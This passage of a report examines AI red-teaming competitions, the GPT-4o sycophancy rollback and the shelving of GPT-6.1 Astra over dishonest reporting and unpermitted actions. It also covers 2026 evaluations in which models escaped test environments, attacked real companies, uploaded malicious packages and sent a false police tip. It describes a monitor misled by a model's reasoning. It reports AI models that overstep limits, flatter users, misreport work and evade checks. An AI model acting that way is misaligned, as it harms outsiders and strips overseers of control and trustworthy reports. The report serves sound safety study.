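Competitions bring in many more people, but they usually focus less on fixing and retesting a particular system. At the 2023 DEF CON event, 2,244 people tested eight language models over two and a half days, according to the organisers' report, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. They held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, including hacking and misinformation. Business Wire's press release *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic,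 Google, Meta and OpenAI among the developers that supplied models.

That is fewer than eight conversations per person, enough to find common failures but not to wear down a strong safeguard. CyberScoop reported that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. Developers had little time to fix anything and have the same people try again. For the next challenge, organisers wanted major flaws in a model instead of one-off jailbreaks, the winner explains in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a post from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

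Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a much larger competition with the UK institute in March and April 2025, offering $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated situations. For example, an agent might have access to medical records and instructions not to reveal one patient's records to another. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

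Many of the successful attacks also worked on other models. Those that worked on stronger models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt at each forbidden behaviour, the attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attempts they produced nearly all of them on most models.

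Those percentages describe attacks the organisers had picked because they worked. They are a good guide to the danger of a known attack spreading, but not to how hard it is to find a new one. Developers therefore have good reason to test their own models against attacks that worked on a competitor's.

Newer and more capable models were not reliably safer. In the UK AI Security Institute's analysis of the competition data, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute thinks a developer's investment in safeguards matters more.

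### How to read a success rate

The competition's success rate depends on whether it is measured by attempt, session or target behaviour. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million), as did 12.7% of sessions, in which a participant could make several attempts. Measured by behaviour, the rate was 100%, because participants eventually got every model to produce every target behaviour.

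None of them is a count of flaws. In a review of its work in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that the competition had identified 62,000 "vulnerabilities", but that is the number of successful attempts, and many participants may have exploited the same weakness.

In an invented example, two testers, Ana and Ben, each make 1,000 attempts to get the shop chain's hiring chatbot to break its rules. Ana finds one trick early and, because there is a prize for each success, keeps resending it with small changes. It works 900 times. Ben tries 1,000 different ideas, and ten work, each through a different flaw.

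Together they succeeded in 910 of 2,000 attempts, a rate of 45.5%. But the chatbot has only 11 known flaws, and it doesn't fail with 45.5% of ordinary applicants.

If the chatbot's maker fixes the flaw behind Ana's trick and both testers repeat exactly what they did before, the success rate falls from 45.5% to 0.5%, even though ten of the 11 flaws remain. Fixing Ben's ten flaws instead would have lowered the rate only to 45%. The people running a retest therefore need to record which flaws remain and give testers time to look for new ones.

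A model that resists almost every attack can still be vulnerable to an attacker who tries many times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections in outside material, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would get through at least once 98% of the time with Sol and 19% with Astra. For some other tests, OpenAI uses a stricter measure that credits the model only if it withstands every attack in the series.

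Testing with old attacks can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, which makes the set a fairer test of Astra but doesn't fix the comparison with Sol. If the hacking tests used similar prompts, some of Astra's gain over Sol comes from the choice of attacks.

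### What a harder target is worth

These tests are less open to the charge of "security theater" than many others, because the developers published results from before and after specific repairs. The results show that repairs can block known attacks and make new ones take longer to find. In the UK institute's comparison, the time experts needed to find an attack rose from minutes to hours, which would probably discourage someone acting on impulse but not a criminal gang that can pay an expert for a day.

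Attackers can also share a jailbreak until the developer blocks it, so the time the developer takes to notice and fix it may matter as much as the hours needed to find it. Companies could report this delay alongside their attack success rates.

Attackers can also choose among models. Raising the cost of breaking one model from $58 to $14,000 helps little if another with similar abilities can still be broken for $58. The UK institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, a strong safeguard on a leading model mainly delays misuse until the same ability is available without a safeguard. The institute thinks governments and others could use that time to prepare.

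None of these tests measured whether real misuse fell. Paid testers' success rates can't show how many people tried to misuse a model, what they would have done with its answers, or whether they went elsewhere after a refusal. A company's count of banned accounts wouldn't be a reliable measure either, because better filters catch more people, so the count could rise while misuse falls.

Attacks with biological weapons are so rare that no one could detect a decline over a few years, but hacking is common enough to study. When a company introduces stronger filters, investigators could compare how often its model appears in real break-ins before and after, and do the same for models whose safeguards did not change. They would also need the total number of AI-assisted break-ins, because if that stayed the same while the company's model appeared less often, the criminals had probably switched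 models.

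## Whether test findings change release decisions: GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer that finds a weak safeguard can usually repair it and release the model anyway. Holding back the whole model is a much bigger sacrifice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers felt something was slightly off. It withdrew the update within days. In September 2026, by contrast, it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in internal tests.

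From what OpenAI has explained, neither decision depended on red-teaming. But the same people decide whether to act on a red team's findings, and they must weigh bad news about a model against their reasons for releasing it.

### The update that flattered its users

The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote some.

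The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the part of the scoring that had limited sycophancy.

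OpenAI described five kinds of check that it used before releasing a model:

| Check | What it involved | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Standard sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert trials | Experienced staff talking to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks" | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
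| User experiment | A small number of users trying the new version, with their ratings and usage compared | Users seemed to like it |
| Red-teaming | Attacks by staff and outsiders on frontier models or risky new features | None mentioned |

Frontier models are a company's most advanced models. This update was one of a series to a model that was almost a year old, so OpenAI may well not have red-teamed the update.

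OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

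### Why the favourable results won

A few testers had a bad feeling about a GPT-4o update before its release, though its test results were good. OpenAI released it because users who had tried it responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user experiment was a poor way to detect sycophancy. It measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also just trained the model partly on users' approval. A sycophantic update could therefore do at least as well in the experiment as a good one.

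Averages also hide rare harms. Suppose 10,000 people try an update, and it encourages ten of them to do something dangerous. If thousands of others enjoy its warmer tone, the average rating goes up, and some of the ten may have given it a thumbs-up too. At the same rate, the update would encourage 500,000 out of 500 million users to do something dangerous.

The automated tests looked good because none of them specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a test that an update had to pass. The expert testers had not been explicitly told to look for sycophancy either, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

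A vague doubt can still be better evidence than a high rating. Suppose that one update in 20 is seriously sycophantic. Users like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 70% of the sound ones, while testers feel uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the sound ones. If users like an update and testers feel uneasy about it, the odds that it is sycophantic are:

(1 ÷ 19) × (0.9 ÷ 0.7) × (0.6 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.20

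The probability of a serious fault rises from 5% to about 17%, and the users' approval contributes slightly to the increase. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two signals as independent, but a risk that high would probably justify another week of testing.

The testers' doubts about this update may seem more significant in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they usually had, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem.

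A red team might have found the problem quickly if its threat model had included an unwell or lonely person who wanted the chatbot to agree with them. An impact assessment that covered what people use ChatGPT for might have revealed it earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had started to ask for deeply personal advice, and that the company had not made this use a primary focus.

### What OpenAI changed

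In May 2025, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain models early and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

More importantly, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and hallucination (making things up) as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgement. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. A test used that way can be accurate and still have no effect on a release, because no result, however bad, would block it.

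The sycophancy tests are a narrower remedy because they should help catch the same fault if it recurs, but probably not one that nobody has anticipated. OpenAI accepted that its tests would not catch everything.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal on 28 September, reports that the company dropped the October release. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters story, also attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing.

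Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment (how well a model does what people want). It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Each fault makes the other worse. A user can restore a backup if an agent admits that it deleted the wrong folder, but if the agent reports that everything went well, the user may not notice until the backup is gone too.

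The second fault was also closely related to what made the model useful. Beaumont (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence helps an agent get past a software bug, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is a rule about what the agent may access or change.

In the statements that newspapers quoted, Jain gave neither GPT-6.1 Astra's scores nor the scores it needed. She said it "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a near miss. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was a fairly demanding comparison. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra but still better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though outsiders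 can't tell without the scores.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, gives some idea of what the tests may have involved. According to a Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release. OpenAI runs alignment tests before staff use the model in their ordinary work. Some check for a specific failure, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of work done with Codex to measure how the new model tends to behave.

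OpenAI runs more of these tests before a public release. It also runs automated red-teaming on its frontier models and brings in outside testers for the most capable ones. Staff review the warnings that monitoring systems raised while employees used the model. The reasons Jain gave match the alignment tests, which were probably mostly automated. She did not cite a successful attack, an expert's hunch or an experiment with users.

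It isn't clear who made the final decision. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes it as "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part. Under the process published in November, an internal Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees them. Either body may have been involved in the September decision, but the November document is not evidence that it was.

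OpenAI shelved one planned update after GPT-6 Astra had already been released. Reports differed on whether the decision was final. Beaumont called it a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI would focus on making future, more capable models safer. Neither The Wall Street Journal nor The Washington Post gave a new release date, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

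GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. The release doesn't by itself show that OpenAI fixed the two faults. The company could have corrected them in training, added safeguards around the model, or decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Running the same alignment tests on GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 would show which models were more honest and which stayed within their permissions.

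The shelving is unusually clear evidence that test findings changed a release decision, because OpenAI had planned a release and dropped it over the results. It is much harder to say whether this prevented any harm, since nobody outside OpenAI had used the model widely and some customers may have used a competitor's agent instead.

### When a finding changes a decision

The two decisions probably differ in part because OpenAI had measurements to act on in 2026, whereas in 2025 it ignored a feeling. But some of the difference must come from how the company treated its evidence, because under its April 2025 process even a bad score for deception would not normally have blocked a release. In September 2026, deception was one of the two stated reasons for blocking one.

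Test findings can change a release decision only if somebody has the authority to act on them. GPT-4o's testers could report their doubts, but the company weighed those doubts against more favourable results. The head of safety systems publicly explained why GPT-6.1 Astra would not be released, which suggests that her side of the company had considerable influence. The red-teamer in China who broke into a weather-prediction system had a more dramatic finding than either of these, but his managers told him to stop.

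It also helps to set a threshold before the results come in, because a team with a nearly finished product and happy test users can find reasons to discount almost any bad result. Spotify's teams had asked for such thresholds. OpenAI had strengthened its alignment thresholds in the summer of 2026, after its models got into another company's systems during a test. Outsiders can't check whether the threshold for GPT-6.1 Astra was among those strengthened, or exactly how high it was.

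A company can't mechanically apply the threshold "no worse than the last model" to every test. If a new model is as good as the old one and the company runs 40 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a false decline, there is an 87% chance that at least one will show one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The company has to decide in advance which tests can block a release and how large a decline must be to do so.

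A threshold can also apply earlier in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the Journal reported the shelving, recommends requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Reisman and colleagues similarly proposed assessing a system before signing a contract.

Finally, the organisation has to be able to tolerate a delay. Delaying the GPT-4o update would have caused little disruption, because the existing version worked and OpenAI went back to it within about a day of deciding to. OpenAI released the update anyway, so being able to tolerate a delay is not enough without the authority to stop a release or a threshold for stopping it.

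Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a more capable product, but several things made this easier. Its predecessor was only weeks old, and OpenAI had already paused some work on its most advanced models that summer. OpenAI was also under political pressure because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and a company facing questions about misbehaving agents had good reason to look careful. OpenAI may have withheld the model both out of sincere concern and because doing so was convenient.

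Those conditions might not last. OpenAI proposes shared safety standards for AI developers in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. If so, a finding like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra may have less effect when a competitor is about to release something better.

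Partial release can make caution easier by giving a company an option between selling a model to everyone and shelving it. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes how Anthropic limits the full hacking abilities of its Mythos models to a restricted programme, Project Glasswing. Google offers only vetted defenders a version of Gemini with looser restrictions on hacking.

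Anthropic and Google restricted models because of what the models could do. These restrictions are the closest parallels at other developers, but they are weaker evidence that tests change decisions, because outsiders can't tell whether a company had planned the restriction from the start. GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative because OpenAI had intended to release it.

### How often this happens

Two decisions at one company can't show how often test findings change releases, especially when both became public because something went wrong. Zeff called the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case among major developers. The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined and Microsoft's published case studies include no such decision. But companies may delay models without telling anyone, and those cases would go uncounted.

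In another case OpenAI has described, the finding came from use instead of a test. After incidents with a new model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's use inside the company and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that when the model improved on those tests, it also behaved more safely in later use. Although this is OpenAI's assessment of its own model, it is useful evidence, because a threshold is only worth enforcing if the test predicts what happens after release.

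Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, but argues that a private company should not make such decisions. The same organisation built the model, chose the tests, set the standard for passing and decided what to do about the result, so it could lower that standard for the next model without outsiders noticing. An outside regulator would not have this conflict of interest, but it would need access to the tests early enough to act on them, and it might not have spotted the faults as quickly as the researchers who worked with the model.

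OpenAI has begun to give outside evaluators more access. In October 2026 METR, an AI evaluation group, reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules for settling disputes and publishing results. If the assessors publish their findings alongside OpenAI's decisions, outsiders could count how often a bad result delays a release.

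## Security tests that reached real systems in 2026

The incident that preceded OpenAI's stricter alignment thresholds happened during a test of hacking ability. Instead of working on the test problem, the model used a previously unknown flaw to escape the test environment and reach the internet. Over five days it broke into several outside computers and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it was apparently looking for the answers to the test.

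OpenAI disclosed this in July 2026. By the end of September, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported that models they were testing had acted against real companies or people. Meta and Google had confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

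Red-teamers usually attack a model, but in these tests the model is the attacker. The developer wants to know how much damage it could do if a criminal used it. The usual format is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers run such tests without the filters that protect released models, because these would block the hacking and hide what the model can do. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that removing the filters is safe only if the test is properly contained.

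### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it reported on 30 July. It found a fourth in August, after it gathered records for METR and discovered some runs that the first review had missed. Anthropic describes all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

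The same outside partner, Irregular, had built all the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It spent most of the run trying to open an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, within an hour. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. The model got into one of these companies' databases.
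- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise.
- An internal research model couldn't reach its target, so it looked for others and broke into one company's system. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
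- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the session open. It went on to break into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

### How the company's judgement changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. In September, it called the behaviour misaligned and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now faulted the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

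Three experiments with Mythos 5 support the new view. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, while the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the run. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but rarely did so in the middle of a task.

In the second experiment, the researchers replayed the moment before the model committed to uploading the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the extra signs, which suggests that its stated doubts had little effect on what it did. A direct statement that it was on the public internet stopped the upload, but in 22% of those replays the model then looked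 for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The third experiment tested a reminder about which systems the model was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. The original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours each, so a single rule at the start might not have been enough.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued goals of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

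### Tests with deliberate internet access

AISI's incident had a different cause. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access, to match the tools a human attacker would have. From 26 July, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 actions the testers had not approved, according to the AI Incident Database. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says nobody came to real-world harm.

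Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%). The three incidents Anthropic found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500. The second rate may greatly understate how common the behaviour is, because those 141,006 runs covered many models and exercises, and in most of them the model may never have found a way out or had any reason to look for one.

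A test can also affect real systems when nobody has told the model to attack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to get at data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the hacking incidents.

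On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form saying it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

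On 7 October, Anthropic told Philadelphia police about a false homicide tip its AI had sent them 81 days earlier. The company took more than two months to discover the tip, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

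### Assessing the test itself

The police tip is the kind of problem an impact assessment should identify. Anyone who lists the people who could be affected by a test on random web pages will soon think of those who read submitted forms, such as police officers, hospital staff, and perhaps a victim's family. The testers could then use saved copies of the pages or prevent the model from submitting anything.

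People running a hacking test need to ask similar questions: what the model could reach if the containment failed, whether the fictional company shares a name with a real one, whether the model can give up, who is watching during an overnight run, and who will warn outsiders if something goes wrong. The answers might have prevented or shortened several of the incidents. Anthropic's own list of missed precautions includes checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran.

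Disconnecting the test environment from the internet is the most obvious precaution, but OpenAI's model got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Containment also has to improve as models do. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest practice network AISI had built.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered its test design, and it was ready to resume most of the tests, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).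 It now has monitors that halt a run if a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

Monitors need testing too. Anthropic checked whether one of its existing monitoring systems, which uses a language model to review records after a run, would have caught the PyPI incident. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, which also misled the monitor. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

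The safest design is to simulate everything. AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra before its release, using language models to simulate the outside world. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This is consistent with OpenAI's more favourable overall comparison of Astra with Sol, because AISI tested a narrow situation with the hacking filters off.

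### When a model suspects a test

Testing in a simulation protects outsiders, but a model may detect that it is in one. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

This matters if the suspicion changes what the model does. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will measure a failure rate of about 1.8% (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20%). If it suspects a test in only 10% of runs in ordinary use, its failure rate there will be about 18% (0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20%), ten times as high. Even if a model considers that it might be in a test, that doesn't prove it behaves differently as a result.

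Testers could count only the runs in which the model states no suspicion of being tested, but if it states suspicion in 96% of runs, a set of 500 would leave only 20. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true failure rate in such runs could be as high as 14%. A model might also suspect a test without writing that it does.

In the 2026 incidents, models' suspicion that they were in a simulation seems to have made their behaviour worse. They attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. When Anthropic later recreated the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 did severe harm only in runs where it had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. A developer could therefore dismiss the bad result as a model playing along with an obvious simulation.

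Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has called its surroundings fake. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

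Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the apparent improvement in newer models came from better training or from the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### What the developers learned

There is a good case for running these tests despite the incidents. The tests exposed recklessness that Anthropic's pre-release checks had missed, which let the company study it. The filters on released models might have hidden the fault for longer, since Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

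Anthropic traced part of the problem to a choice it had made in training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation. Employees found it more usable, so Anthropic chose it. As with the GPT-4o update, the developer put people's preference for a product ahead of a mild warning. Anthropic now calls the choice a mistake, and has found that more training on impossible tasks reduces biased reasoning.

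It also added recreations of the incidents to its standard pre-release tests. The table shows two of these recreations. In the first, the model gets a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems. In the second, it gets an ordinary programming job that it can't finish without crossing the boundary of its test environment.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its environment |
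|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because the software that runs the exercise is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

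The people put at risk by these tests had not agreed to take part. The risk to them was also largely unnecessary, because Anthropic could reproduce the behaviour in a simulation once it knew what to look for. Before the summer, it had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

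## How far the practices have spread among AI developers

Spotify, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published information on how they assess or test their systems. Companies that publish nothing are much harder to study, so these four may be unusually careful, or just unusually open. No survey appears to have measured what share of AI developers carry out impact assessments or red-teaming, but several broader studies give a rough idea of what is common.

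### Impact assessments at more than 60 companies

The Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, consulted more than 60 companies in 2024 through a workshop, other meetings and private interviews. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) reports that the companies typically went through four steps, though not always in the same order. They decided that a system needed an assessment, gathered information about it, weighed its risks against its benefits, and chose and tested ways to manage the risks. Many repeated the assessment, for example before launch and after a major change.

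Companies that bought their AI from suppliers often had trouble with the second step. Some suppliers withheld information for commercial reasons, and others didn't have it. If the shop chain asked what text its hiring chatbot had learned from, the maker might not know, because it had built the chatbot on another company's language model. The question might also reach a salesperson or lawyer who couldn't answer it.

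Several companies told Berrick that suppliers had become more open in recent years. One company got answers by citing its legal obligations and the risk to the supplier's reputation. Companies sometimes asked well-known suppliers fewer questions, which saves time, but how well known a supplier is provides only weak evidence about a particular product.

The fourth step was also difficult, because companies often couldn't tell whether a mitigation had reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Some harms have no agreed measure. Even where a measure exists, a chatbot that produces fewer stereotypes in testing may still produce many when users ask different questions. Spotify's teams had similar problems, so the problems were probably not limited to music streaming.

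Companies also used assessments to protect themselves. A company with valuable trade secrets might focus on the risk of leaking them. When risk managers concluded that a project was very risky, senior managers sometimes resisted and asked them to look for mitigations instead. An assessment in such a company might improve a product but would be unlikely to stop it.

The companies in this study were probably better organised than most, since many were members of the forum and had senior privacy staff. Berrick also refers to "many" or "some" companies without giving numbers, and doesn't separate those that develop AI from those that only use it. The study is therefore good evidence of what goes wrong at companies that take assessments seriously, but not of how common such companies are.

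### From 38 methods to one standard

A few years ago, people who wanted to assess an AI system had a confusing choice of methods. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) collected 181 documents by September 2021 and found 38 that gave practical instructions. These included short blog posts, spreadsheets, online surveys and long reports. The methods had some features in common, but their designers didn't fully agree on what an assessment should contain, how to structure it or how to carry it out.

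Of the 38 methods in the review, academic institutions had produced 16, public bodies nine, and companies or industry groups only five. Most were therefore proposals by people who would not have to use them on their own products. The researchers also wrote to 242 organisations to ask about other methods, but companies may have kept some private. The review counted methods, not completed assessments, so its figures do not show how widely any method was used.

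ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments to any organisation that develops or uses AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers when to do an assessment, who should be responsible, how to approve the result and how to monitor the system afterwards. Assessors describe the system's data, its intended and unintended uses, foreseeable misuse, the people it affects, and its benefits and harms. The standard includes an example template. ISO (2025) recommends carrying out assessments from the design stage until after release.

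A company starting from scratch therefore no longer has to choose among dozens of competing methods. But the standard leaves the hardest decisions to each organisation, which sets its own thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. Two retail chains could follow the standard faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same hiring chatbot. It is only guidance, so it doesn't require either chain to publish its assessment or show it to an outsider.

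According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose models and suit systems with a narrow purpose. Leading developers have meanwhile adopted their own safety practices, which often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

### What developers report about social harms

Outsiders can judge a company's tests only if the company reports them. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers had published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for seven kinds of social impact in each developer's report and scored the level of detail:

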